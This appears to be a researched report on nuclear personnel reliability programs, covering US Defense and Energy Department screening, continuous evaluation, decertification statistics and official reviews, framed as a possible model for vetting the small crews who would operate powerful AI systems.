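# Nuclear Personnel Reliability Programs as Models for Vetting Small Crews of Critical-System Operators

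## Why states vet the people who handle nuclear weapons

Under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the United States Defense Department certifies people for nuclear weapons duties and keeps evaluating them while they hold those duties. Other nuclear states have their own arrangements. Custodial vetting is the general name for any state's system of choosing and watching the people who physically hold or operate its nuclear weapons.

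All such systems exist because a small number of people work within reach of something whose misuse would be catastrophic. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford physician Abrams (1991) reported that about 5,000 servicemen worked at the submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, and that 1,024 of them held PRP certification. They handled 1,700 nuclear weapons, 1,500 of them aboard Trident submarines. Far fewer people took part in a launch. Before missiles could be launched from silos, four officers in two separate underground control centers each had to decide to go ahead after an authorization code arrived, and any other center could send a command to block them.

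### Insiders, reliability and loyalty

An insider is a person whose authorized access would let them do harm, whether or not anyone suspects them of intending it. A fire-control technician on a Trident submarine, who would help carry out an order to fire its 24 missiles, is an insider from the first day of the job. A custodian is anyone who physically holds or operates the weapons, such as a Marine guarding a storage site. Unauthorized use means arming, launching, firing or releasing a weapon without a valid order. For example, a bomber crew might mistake a nearby nuclear accident for the start of a war and decide on its own to attack.

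Reliability is the tendency to carry out duties soundly, safely and by the rules. A launch officer shows it when he tells his commander that he has stopped sleeping and stays off duty until a doctor clears him. Political loyalty is attachment to a particular leader, party or faction rather than to the state or its law. The Soviet forces looked for something like political loyalty in some recruits. By Abrams's account, they reserved demanding services such as the strategic rocket forces for intelligent recruits with "sound" political backgrounds.

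These two qualities can conflict. If a head of government telephones with an irregular order and an officer insists on a properly authenticated one, the officer is being reliable, but the head of government may see him as disloyal. American rules have not always kept the two terms distinct. A 1981 Defense Department directive, quoted in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986), restricted PRP posts to people of "unswerving loyalty, integrity, trustworthiness, and discretion of the highest order". That wording does not specify what the loyalty is owed to, though American officers swear their oath to the Constitution.

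The PRP divides positions into critical ones, which combine access to the weapons with technical knowledge of them, and controlled ones, which usually involve access alone. In the 1980s, critical positions included pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft and commanders of the units that deliver the weapons, while controlled positions included guards and supply staff. A position's class did not depend on whether its holder could fire the weapons. Abrams lists the launch personnel in missile silos as controlled, while the Navy counted its submarine fire-control technicians as critical. For both classes, a certifying official, who is a commander or a commander's delegate, judges whether the person is reliable enough for the duty.

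### How sealed weapons changed the problem

In the late 1940s, nuclear bombs were slow to misuse because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon, and preparing a strike took many hours of complicated work by highly trained people. In the early 1950s, preparation time fell to a few hours or less, but the material was still kept separate in peacetime. In wartime, automatic mechanisms would insert it in flight, shortly before the intended detonation. Later, sealed-pit weapons had the nuclear core permanently installed, so someone who meant to misuse one no longer had to assemble it first. These weapons needed little or no maintenance and could stand on alert, ready within minutes.

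This history comes from Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret study by the company that ran one of the US weapons laboratories. By then the worry had been building for several years. Iklé (1958), at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. The strategist Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit about accidental war than analysts had. He mentioned, among the hints then in circulation, that personnel screening on either side might let a psychotic through. In June 1960 the Defense Department issued formal safety standards, one of which required "positive measures" against any deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without war orders or the direction of a competent authority.

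The Sandia engineers sorted nuclear hazards into four groups. Equipment could fail spontaneously, or because fire, shock or stray signals set it off. People could cause a detonation by accident, or they could cause one on purpose without authority. The engineers gave this last group most of their attention, and they saw several ways in which it might happen:

- a crew uses its weapons because of faulty local intelligence, or because it misreads a nuclear accident nearby;
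- an enemy agent commits sabotage;
- a person with access acts in a psychotic state;
- someone takes over and uses American weapons deployed with allied forces.

Vetting could address only some of the fears of 1961. Psychiatric screening could help with the one item on the list that involves mental illness, and background investigations could help identify a saboteur. Neither could do much about a sane and patriotic crew that believed a false report, and neither could control what an allied government might do with weapons on its own soil.

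Those fears also exposed a weakness in the existing safety devices, which engineers had designed to guard against mistakes. A sensor that blocks arming until it detects the acceleration of a real flight will prevent a technician from arming the weapon by connecting the wrong cable, but it gives less protection against someone who wants the weapon to go off and has time to study it. Sandia Corporation described human behavior as "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety", and noted that training manuals explained the weapons' internal workings in more detail than anyone in the field needed.

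Yet all four of its recommendations on deliberate acts dealt with hardware or information. They called for coded controls on alert weapons and on those deployed with allied forces, less detailed manuals, better resistance to tampering, and a quick way to disable or destroy a weapon about to fall into unfriendly hands. Choosing the people was left to the Defense Department. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates the PRP to the early 1960s in *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) and describes it as one of several programs for keeping nuclear weapons safe.

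Not everyone welcomed the idea that nuclear crews might be a hazard. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified records, recounts an episode from a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official who helped finish the 1961 study. Sandia staff had been calling their flight sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers bluntly told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel.

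In 1963, however, Christy and Rasmussen, whom Abrams quotes, reported from medical experience that the Navy's most potentially dangerous situations had involved people who showed no psychiatric disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties. If that is right, a single examination before people start is not enough, and they also need to be evaluated through observation, record checks and reporting for as long as they hold the post. Abrams, citing Joel Larus's 1970 study of the human reliability problem, dates the first serious concern about drug use among nuclear personnel to 1970.

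### The size of the program

The Defense Department's annual totals, which Abrams compiled for 1975 to 1990, show that the program shrank by about 18,000 people in the ten years to 1985 and by another 35,000 in the next five. GAO also puts the 1990 total at about 66,500, including 1,800 civilians. The latest published count is in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017).

| Year | Certified under the PRP | Air Force security forces under a separate standard |
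|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | none |
| 1980 | 114,028 | none |
| 1985 | 101,598 | none |
| 1990 | 66,510 | none |
| 2016 | 10,603 | 36,464 |

The figure in the last row fell from 66,510 to 10,603 partly because, by 2016, the Air Force had moved its security forces out of the PRP and into a separate program, Arming and Use of Force, which also governs who may carry a firearm on duty. GAO adds the two groups together and counts 47,067 people who met the personnel requirements for nuclear duty. The PRP figure alone is too low to compare with 1990 because it omits the Air Force's security forces, but the combined figure may be too high if some of those forces did not work near nuclear weapons. Of the 10,603 people still in the PRP, the Air Force had 5,919, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111.

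Abrams, relying on a Pentagon official, thought the earlier decline in the number of people to be vetted probably came from having fewer weapons and storage sites, and also from automated security and surveillance systems, which were already taking over part of the custodians' work and reducing the number of guards.

### What locks and paired crews leave over

Vetting supplements two other safeguards, one procedural and one technical. A two-person rule bars anyone from having access to a weapon alone, so a harmful act needs a second participant. A coded lock, known as a Permissive Action Link, prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command.

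Vetting makes the two-person rule more effective. Suppose, for illustration, that two in every hundred crew members would misuse a weapon and that commanders pair crews at random. In about four pairs out of 10,000, both members would be willing to misuse it. If vetting removed half of the people who would misuse a weapon, that number would fall to about one in 10,000, a quarter of what it was. This gain depends on the two people being independent of each other, which they may not be if they are friends with a shared grievance, or a persuasive senior officer and a pliant junior.

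Coded locks have gaps of a different kind. As of 1991, according to Abrams, the Navy had none on its submarine missiles, and a captain and several officers could physically launch them without higher authorization. The Navy maintained that at least 30 people aboard would have to cooperate, though others put the number lower. Abrams thought shorter-range weapons were the greater danger, since commanders in a crisis would be likely to hand out the codes early to avoid delay. Once a crew has the code, the lock no longer prevents it from using the weapon without authorization.

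People with technical knowledge can also get around a barrier. The National Security Archive, again drawing on Stevens's history, reports that a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could send a missile into powered flight by tampering with the metal shields around sensitive launch circuits. The Navy eventually had to change equipment and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars. In 1961, Sandia Corporation had conceded that it was probably impossible to build a weapon that nobody could use without the code, whatever their skill, tools and information. Its engineers hoped to make tampering slow enough for someone else to intervene, but that person would also have to be reliable. They also warned that an enemy might exploit a central control system to disable much of the arsenal, which is one reason a state may not want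 the strongest lock it can build.

It is hard to say how much vetting has contributed to the safety record of nuclear weapons. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, notes that in the first 70 years of the nuclear age no warhead detonated by accident or was launched without authorization, despite a number of close calls. That record speaks well of the safeguards as a whole, but their effects are hard to separate because locks, paired crews and vetting all operated at once, and the National Security Archive attributes some of the success to luck. Abrams, who thought the PRP badly needed strengthening, considered a lone madman at the controls a far less significant concern than the ordinary loss of efficiency and judgment that comes with psychological disorders. He worried about alcohol and drugs for the same reason. On this view, vetting is useful mostly for routine problems, such as taking a hungover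 technician off the job before he makes a mistake.

With nuclear weapons, states put enormous power within reach of small crews, and they may do so again with AI systems. Work that now takes thousands of officials, analysts or soldiers could come to depend on the few people who operate the AI systems that do it. Those operators would be insiders, and even with locks and paired controls, the state would still depend on them to some extent, as it does on missile crews. Can a state vet them in the same way, and if so, would the vetting make them reliable to the law or to whoever controls the vetting?

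## Screening and certification in the US program

Air Force officers who will launch land-based missiles enter the PRP during training. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual that applies to every service, sets the rules for admission. The department last amended it in May 2022, to update references and office names. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of rules of the renamed Department of War, still listed that version as current. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which reprints the manual with additions, also covers missile crews.

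The Department of Defense calls the PRP "the commander's program" and holds the commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit for duty. The certifying official must also hold a PRP position and have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging their fitness. A more senior reviewing official manages the program and must screen and certify the certifying official before that person can certify anyone else.

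### Classifying the post

The officer's unit must classify her job as critical or controlled before anyone examines her. Abrams found silo launch personnel listed as controlled in the 1980s, but the department now lists missile crew members as critical. The critical category includes any post whose holder can directly or indirectly cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon.

Most other posts still depend on access and technical knowledge, which the manual defines exactly. Access means an opportunity to tamper with or modify a weapon, its critical components, or the coded material that controls its use. A visitor does not have access if certified people who could detect a wrongful act are escorting or watching him. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to deliberately do something to a weapon that normal monitoring could miss and that could arm, release, detonate, disable or impair it.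 A technician who replaces a weapon's limited-life components therefore holds a critical post, a crane operator who moves weapons holds a controlled one, and a cook at the same base needs no certification.

Units must keep these posts to the minimum the mission needs, and certifying officials review the list every year. Critical posts require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, which involves a deeper background investigation than the Secret eligibility required for controlled posts. The investigation must normally have closed within the last five years.

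### Investigation, records and interview

*DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), the Department of Defense policy that the manual carries out, requires the officer to be a US citizen. Investigators check records and interview people with information about her. The certifying official then confirms that she is eligible for the clearance, and can request a new investigation if significant damaging information turns up later.

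People in designated nuclear command-and-control posts must also accept random polygraph examinations of "counterintelligence scope", which focus on matters such as espionage and sabotage. One such post gives its holder access both to the processes for authenticating orders and to a means of transmitting an order to release weapons. A launch officer who only receives orders does not obviously fit that description. Random timing keeps people from preparing for a known date, but researchers dispute the accuracy of polygraph examinations.

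Medical staff review the officer's health records, including mental health records. They refer anything questionable to a competent medical authority, a specially trained clinician who may be a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The military can disclose a service member's health information for this purpose without her authorization, but civilians and contractors must authorize the disclosure. If the records are inadequate, the medical authority examines her and includes a mental health consultation "when indicated". The manual does not require a candidate with an unremarkable record to take a psychological test or see a psychologist. A hidden disorder of the kind that worried Sandia's engineers in 1961 would therefore have to be detected through the records, the interview or later observation.

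The certifying official reviews the officer's personnel file in detail, along with other official records and what people on the base know about her conduct. Drug testing is mandatory, but each service decides how much to do. The Department of the Air Force requires every certified service member to take a test each calendar year. The officer must also show the potential to do the job competently.

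Finally, the certifying official must interview the candidate in person, separately from any routine orientation for newcomers. The interview covers the program's standards and why her work matters to national security. She also learns that she must report her own problems and that her colleagues will watch for them too.

### The criteria and the judgment

To be certified, the officer must be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient and flexible enough to work in an emergency. She needs good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and "allegiance to the United States". She must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

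Some of these criteria are hard to apply. The department does not define a positive attitude, though it lists poor attitude or lack of motivation as a warning sign under emotional, mental and personality disorders. An officer with moral doubts about using the weapons would presumably have trouble meeting the positive-attitude criterion. The Department of Defense also includes loyalty to the United States in its own definition of reliability.

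The fourth appendix to the manual's procedures lists nine kinds of conduct or condition that can count against a candidate:

- personal conduct, such as dishonesty or a pattern of breaking rules;
- emotional, mental and personality disorders;
- financial trouble;
- criminal conduct;
- misuse of drugs or other substances;
- alcohol use disorder and alcohol-related incidents;
- sexual harassment and assault;
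- security violations;
- misuse of information technology.

Each comes with circumstances that raise concern and others that reduce it. Unpaid debts count against the officer, and so does unexplained wealth, because it may come from crime. The debts matter less if they followed a divorce or a medical emergency and she is making a good-faith effort to repay them. A credible allegation of a crime counts against her even if she was never charged, but an acquittal counts in her favor. Emotional instability after a death in the family need not rule her out if the trouble has passed. The certifying official is not allowed to consider sexual orientation. The official is supposed to consider the whole person and reach what the department calls an "overall common sense judgment".

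That judgment has limits, since any one of six conditions disqualifies a candidate outright:

- failing or refusing the treatment prescribed for alcohol use disorder;
- trafficking, growing, making or selling illegal drugs, including cannabis;
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- revocation of the security clearance;
- loss of confidence by the certifying official in the person's reliability.

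Loss of confidence is the certifying official's opinion, which another person can't check the way they could check a diagnosis or a revoked clearance. It allows a commander to act on well-founded unease that would be hard to prove, but it would also allow a commander to act on personal dislike. The main protection against that is review by someone else.

Certification involves three people with different powers. The medical authority alone determines which medical information bears on an officer's suitability, and then advises the certifying official, who can certify the officer despite a medical concern or refuse without one. The reviewing official may check individual records as necessary but does not have to approve each new certification. A decertification, which removes a person permanently, takes effect only if the reviewing official approves it. Requiring a second official's approval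 only for removal protects members against unfair dismissal, but gives less protection against a certifying official who is careless about admissions or needs to fill a vacancy.

### What GAO found in the files

In its 1992 review, GAO examined, among other things, how certifying officials used their discretion. Its staff visited four nuclear-capable sites and randomly selected personnel and medical folders at three of them. They found that officials had certified some people despite their convictions for drunk driving or admissions of drug use before joining the military.

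At one site, six of the 54 personnel records showed drug use before service. Five of those people had reported using marijuana. The sixth person's personnel record mentioned illegal drugs but did not include which drugs were used, how often or for how long. According to the medical file, this person had admitted in interviews in 1989 and 1990 to using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The folders contained no explanation of why the certifying officials had decided that none of this drug use was serious enough to disqualify anyone.

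Six out of 54 is about 11 percent, but a small sample from one site is weak evidence about the program as a whole. GAO also did not show that any of the six was unreliable, and some marijuana use in high school may have meant very little a decade later. The larger problem was that, without explanations, a reviewer could not tell whether a decision had been careful or whether two officials had treated similar histories alike. The rules at the time made this worse because they gave officials little guidance on how recent or serious a problem had to be. GAO also found that the monitors at some sites, who gathered information from hospitals, clinics and personnel offices, had no access to formal training. In 1989, a contractor had reported much the same about training.

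The Defense Department was already drafting new rules that would allow up to six experimental uses of marijuana-type drugs before service and require a medical evaluation. Officials would also have to keep a written record of the basis for their decisions. The person who had used marijuana 20 to 30 times would have exceeded the draft's limit.

The current manual has no numerical limit. Cannabis use before service does not necessarily exclude a candidate, and the certifying official decides how much it matters after consulting the medical authority. The manual's lists of aggravating and mitigating circumstances give officials more guidance than GAO found in 1992, and training is now required for monitors as well as certifying officials. Certifying officials must document each certification, but the manual does not generally require them to explain why they accepted a candidate despite adverse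 information. A fixed limit is easy to audit but can exclude suitable people for trivial reasons. When officials use their judgment instead, a written explanation is almost the only way for anyone else to check it.

### Interim certification

If a unit needs someone before the investigation is finished, the certifying official can grant interim certification. A candidate for a critical post must have eligibility for Secret from an investigation that closed within the last five years, or for Top Secret from one that closed within the last ten. She cannot have been out of government service or employment for more than 24 months. The new investigation must already be open, and she must have passed every other part of the screening. For a controlled post, eligibility for Secret from an investigation within the last ten years is enough.

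When a member's certification is interim, her supervisors and the guards who control entry to the most sensitive areas must know, and the unit marks her entry credentials to show it. She may not serve in a two-person team with another interim member.

The pairing rule reduces the chance that both members of a crew would misuse a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 fully certified officers would do so, and two in 100 interim officers. A commander has two officers of each kind and must form two crews. If he puts the interim officers together, the chance that one of his crews has two members who would misuse a weapon is about five in 10,000, and most of that risk comes from the interim crew. If he pairs each interim officer with a certified one, the chance falls modestly, to about four in 10,000, and the two crews are equally safe. The rule also limits how far a unit can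 rely on interim members, since they can fill at most half of the places in its two-person teams.

### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department and its contractors, who build and maintain the warheads, have their own vetting system, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*. It requires certification for people who work on nuclear explosives, have access to the quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium that need the most protection, or know the weak points in the security of nuclear shipments. Managers can propose adding other positions, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary. If so, they must adopt those controls where practicable.

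The Energy Department defines reliability more narrowly than the Defense Department does, as a person's ability to follow security and safety rules. Its definition does not mention loyalty, although everyone in its program also needs the department's "Q" clearance. The table compares the main features of the two systems.

| | Personnel Reliability Program | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|
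| Renewal | No annual recertification; continuing evaluation, with a new investigation every five years | Recertification every year |
| Psychological evaluation | Only when something in the records or behavior calls for it | Test and interview at entry, an interview every year, and a test every third year |
| Past hallucinogen use | Permanent bar if the drug could cause flashbacks | Bar for five years after last use, longer if flashbacks occur |
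| Random alcohol tests | No general requirement | At least one every 12 months |
| Who certifies | The commander or a delegate | The site's senior federal manager or a delegate |
| Challenge to removal | Reviewing official checks the case; each service sets its own due process | Hearing before an administrative judge, with possible review by an Under Secretary |

The Energy and Defense Departments can reach opposite conclusions about the same person. Someone who took LSD once at 18 and has had no flashbacks could, at 30, qualify to work on nuclear explosives for the Energy Department, but the Defense Department would have to reject her for a missile crew. Both rules are meant to guard against the same danger, so at least one is probably stricter or looser than it needs to be.

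The Energy Department also divides evaluations among more people. Every year, a supervisor reviews each person from direct knowledge, and a physician does a medical assessment with a psychologist's help. Both need a written analysis of the person's tasks, so they judge fitness for a particular job. A security specialist reviews the personnel security file. A management official then weighs the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the drug and alcohol tests, and the certifying official makes the decision. Officials can reconsider a security concern that was already cleared up and deny certification because of it. They must resolve any remaining doubt against the individual.

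People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone with a confirmed breath test of 0.02 percent or more must go home and may not perform certified duties for 24 hours. The same applies to anyone who fails to appear for an unannounced test within two hours of notice.

This system makes it harder for one friendly or hostile superior to determine the outcome, and it gives a psychologist a regular chance to notice a disorder that the records do not show. It also takes more staff and time. In the PRP, a certifying official who works closely with a crew may notice a change in a crew member long before an annual assessment would reveal it, but the program depends heavily on that official's attention and fairness.

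The regulation behind the Energy Department's program could be given an expiry date. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), part of a presidential effort to make many energy regulations lapse unless renewed, would have ended this one after five years if the Secretary of Energy did not extend it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's analysis, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

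People who lose certification in the Human Reliability Program have stronger appeal rights than the PRP manual provides. The site manager must give written reasons, and the person then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing. At the hearing, the person can bring a lawyer at their own expense, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses before an administrative judge from outside the site's management. Either side can ask an Under Secretary to review the judge's decision.

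Even so, the hearing rules favor the department. The person must show that the manager's decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge may not consider evidence that the person has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of security or safety. A hearing on these terms can correct a plain mistake or a decision with no basis in fact, but it will rarely help someone whose case is close. The regulation offers the hearing only to people whose certification the manager has revoked, not to candidates who were never certified.

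## Continuing evaluation, suspension and removal

A launch officer's certification lasts as long as she holds a certified post and her certifying official judges her reliable, so the official has to learn of changes in her health, conduct or circumstances. For this, the Department of Defense relies on the official's observation, the officer's self-reports, reports from colleagues, notices from medical staff and checks of outside records.

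### Observation and reporting

Certifying officials must observe their people "on a frequent and consistent basis", and they also consider off-duty behavior. Everyone in the program agrees to let the official and the medical authority look at certain medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records.

When people work where their certifying official rarely sees them, the official must write an individual plan for reaching the same level of confidence by other means, such as extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks. Someone of at least one-star or equivalent civilian rank approves each exception, and the Pentagon reviews them all every year. The Department of the Air Force also requires an interview and a check of medical and personnel records when a member returns from more than 60 days of leave, deployment or temporary duty during which nobody could evaluate them.

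The officer must report anything about herself that could affect her reliability, and any other certified person who appears to have such a problem. Under the Air Force's rules, failing to report either can cast doubt on her own reliability. This gives her a reason to report, but she or a friend may lose their post as a result.

An Air Force member in the Personnel Reliability Program must tell clinic staff that she is in the program before they treat her. If someone prescribes her a psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that could impair her ability to make critical decisions, Air Force medical staff must notify the certifying official immediately. The official then decides whether to take her off nuclear duties while she is using the drug.

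The rules withhold some information even from the certifying official. A victim of sexual assault may make a confidential report, but she must tell the medical authority about anything that could affect her work. The medical authority can then advise the official to suspend her without revealing that she is a victim.

### Automated record checks

The 2015 manual requires a new background investigation only every five years, so an arrest in the first year could go unnoticed for another four if nobody reported it. The US government has largely replaced these investigations with continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking records and send an alert when they find something of concern. By 2024 the Air Force was using continuous vetting for the PRP, together with an updated security questionnaire every five years.

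People in national security positions were fully enrolled by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background investigations, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The number that agencies scheduled fell from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 73 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees federal vetting.

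By then, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of everyone the federal government vets. Most of the people not yet covered held less sensitive jobs. All PRP members need at least Secret eligibility, so they belong to the group that agencies enrolled first.

The questionnaire is still used because automated checks work better with current information. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) gives this reason for asking contractors to complete one every five years, more often than some had to before. DCSA also scheduled an April 2026 start for enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds.

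The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. Investigators also have to follow up on the alerts that continuous vetting produces, which is partly why DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the agency has had trouble contacting some of the people who set off alerts.

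An alert about a nuclear crew member is useful only if it reaches the certifying official. The Air Force therefore requires each base's security office to pass relevant alerts to the staff who run the PRP there. Automated checks can find an arrest or an unpaid debt because those leave records, but the program still depends on people to notice insomnia, heavy drinking that has not yet led to an arrest, or a remark about wanting to hurt someone.

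### Suspension, removal and return

After any alcohol-related incident, such as a launch officer's arrest for drunk driving, the certifying official must at least suspend the person involved. Suspected suicidal behavior also leads to automatic suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. In most other cases, the official decides whether to suspend. Anyone may recommend a suspension, but only the certifying official can order one.

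| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Certifying official | Up to 3 months, extendable in 3-month steps to 1 year |
| Written reasons for decertification | Certifying official | Within 15 work days of the decision |
| Notice of the review's outcome | Reviewing official | Within 15 work days |
| Reinstatement | Head of the service or defense agency | None set |

During the suspension, the official investigates the arrest and consults the medical authority. The officer can return to duty as soon as the official is satisfied that she has no drinking problem and that the incident was out of character. If the problem persists, the Department of the Air Force requires officials to finish decertifying her before the year is up. This deadline limits how long she can remain suspended, but it could force a decision before the facts are clear if a court case is slow or treatment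 is long.

The reviewing official can ask the certifying official, the medical authority or the officer for more information before deciding. If the reviewing official approves the decertification, it goes on her permanent record. If not, the Air Force destroys the form and the case file. Destroying these records protects her from a lasting mark based on grounds the reviewing official found insufficient, but it also eliminates evidence of whether a particular certifying official was too quick to remove people.

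A decertified officer can return if the reason for her removal no longer exists. Either official can make the request, and if it succeeds she repeats the whole initial screening. After a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, she must first complete intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare, and then receive a favorable psychological evaluation. In the Air Force, she can also request reconsideration herself, with supporting evidence. Her request goes up the chain of command with recommendations from the certifying and reviewing officials, who may be the people who removed her, and an office at Air Force headquarters decides.

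The Air Force says removal is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline, and tells officials not to remove people merely to avoid risk. However, GAO reported in 2017 that Air Force guards who could not meet the reliability standard had to retrain for another job or leave the service.

### How many people the program removed

The annual totals that Abrams compiled for 1975 to 1990 also count decertifications.

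| Year | Decertified | Total certified | Percent decertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3 |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3 |
| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2 |
| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0 |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8 |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8 |
| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9 |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9 |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6 |
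| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2 |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6 |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7 |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8 |
| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1 |
| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9 |

The program removed about 66,000 people in 16 years. Drug abuse was the most common reason, accounting for 30 percent of removals. Another 20 percent lost certification for what the rules then called aberrant behavior, meaning mental, physical or character traits that would make them unreliable. Courts-martial, serious civil convictions and contempt for authority accounted for 16 percent, poor attitude or motivation for 15 percent, alcohol abuse for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

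The rate stayed close to 5 percent until 1983 and then fell quickly. Abrams thought the main cause was the introduction of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. Drug use was falling across the armed forces. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of respondents had used drugs in the previous 30 days. By 1985 the figure was about 14 percent among those aged 18 to 25, the heaviest users.

The timing fits his explanation fairly well. Testing would at first catch existing users, which could keep removals high, and removals would then fall as fewer people used drugs. The program's shrinking size can't explain much of the sharpest drop, between 1983 and 1985, when decertifications fell by 35 percent and the number of people certified fell by only 3 percent.

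Abrams also considered whether officials had become less strict and found no evidence that they had. His figures on the reasons for removal partly support this. Removals for drug abuse fell considerably, but removals for alcohol abuse rose in number and as a share of the total. If officials had become less strict, they would probably have missed more alcohol abuse too. Better initial screening could also have contributed to the decline, and the annual totals can't separate its effect from that of drug testing.

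The services must still report their decertifications to the Pentagon every year, broken down by reason, region and type of post. GAO later published a figure from a 2016 Air Force review of its guards, but that figure counts people the service had removed or rejected over an unspecified period, so it can't extend Abrams's annual series.

### What 1,900 removals can show

Abrams concluded from the 1990 total that there were on average "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number of people removed over the year, and the number present on a given day also depends on how long each stayed in the program after becoming unreliable.

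If R is the number of people removed each year and T is the average time in years between someone becoming unreliable and being removed, then the force contains about R × T such people at any moment. With 1,900 removals a year:

- if officials take a month on average to remove someone, about 160 are present at any one time;
- if they take six months, 950 are present;
- if they take two years, 3,800 are present.

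Abrams's figure is right only if the average is one year, and he gives no evidence for that. "Unstable" also doesn't describe everyone on the list. Psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for about 27 percent of the 1990 removals, or roughly 510 people. Others lost certification for negligence or a poor attitude, and some removals may have been mistakes.

The calculation also leaves out unreliable people whom the program never found, and there could be many. Officials would remove 1,900 people in a year if 2,000 became unreliable and they found 95 percent of them, or if 19,000 became unreliable and they found 10 percent. The same number of removals could therefore come from a very good program or a very bad one. Certified men from the Bangor submarine base committed several killings in 1989 and 1990, so the program had missed some people, but a handful of cases can't show how many.

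To estimate how many certified people still have undetected problems, officials would have to examine people whether or not anyone suspected them. Random drug tests do this for drug use because they sample the whole group. For psychological problems, the closest equivalent would be to give a random sample of certified people an independent evaluation and count how many had problems their commanders did not know about.

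### The 2014 review

In 2014, after a cheating scandal among missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, retired Air Force General Larry Welch and retired Navy Admiral John Harvey led an outside review of the nuclear forces, published as *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Department of Defense, 2014). The reviewers visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites and listened to people of every rank. They supported the purpose of the PRP but called it "enormously wasteful, harmful" in practice and said it failed to help commanders judge who was fit for duty.

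Their main complaint was that units suspended people because a problem was possible, even with no sign of one. Units suspended people for a broken finger, a sprained ankle, or an eye appointment where the doctor might dilate their pupils. They commonly suspended anyone who saw a doctor or dentist off base, even for routine dental work, until military medical staff had cleared the person to return to duty. This applied to everyone from new recruits to the commander of a wing or a submarine. Units also suspended people during the routine five-year review of their security clearance, even if there was no reason to doubt them.

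The Defense Department's rules required none of this. According to the reviewers, units had added these practices to protect themselves from inspectors, who went through years of records for hundreds of people looking for a missed step. One medical authority responsible for four sites had every newcomer's records reviewed in full, even if the person had already been in the program elsewhere. This could leave a new arrival unable to work for six to eight weeks.

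As a result, the program focused heavily on medical paperwork, and many of its most burdensome procedures dealt with medicines, but commanders and PRP staff were more worried about stress. In 2010, a Defense Science Board task force asked them to compare the risk that a medicine would make someone dangerous around nuclear systems with the risk that stress from work, family or money would. They considered stress by far the greater concern, and the 2014 reviewers heard the same answer.

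These procedures also discouraged people from getting medical care. Some of the most conscientious members went without exams and treatment they needed because an appointment would take them off duty and leave their teammates with the work. Others avoided missile alerts or guard shifts by saying they felt stressed and receiving a suspension, which people in the force called "playing the card".

Both kinds of behavior make the program's information less reliable. Conscientious people have reason to hide their problems if reporting a harmless one leads to suspension, and commanders have reason to doubt reports of stress when these get people out of unpleasant work. The reviewers also thought the procedures signaled to crews that their leaders did not trust them, even though those leaders trusted them with nuclear weapons.

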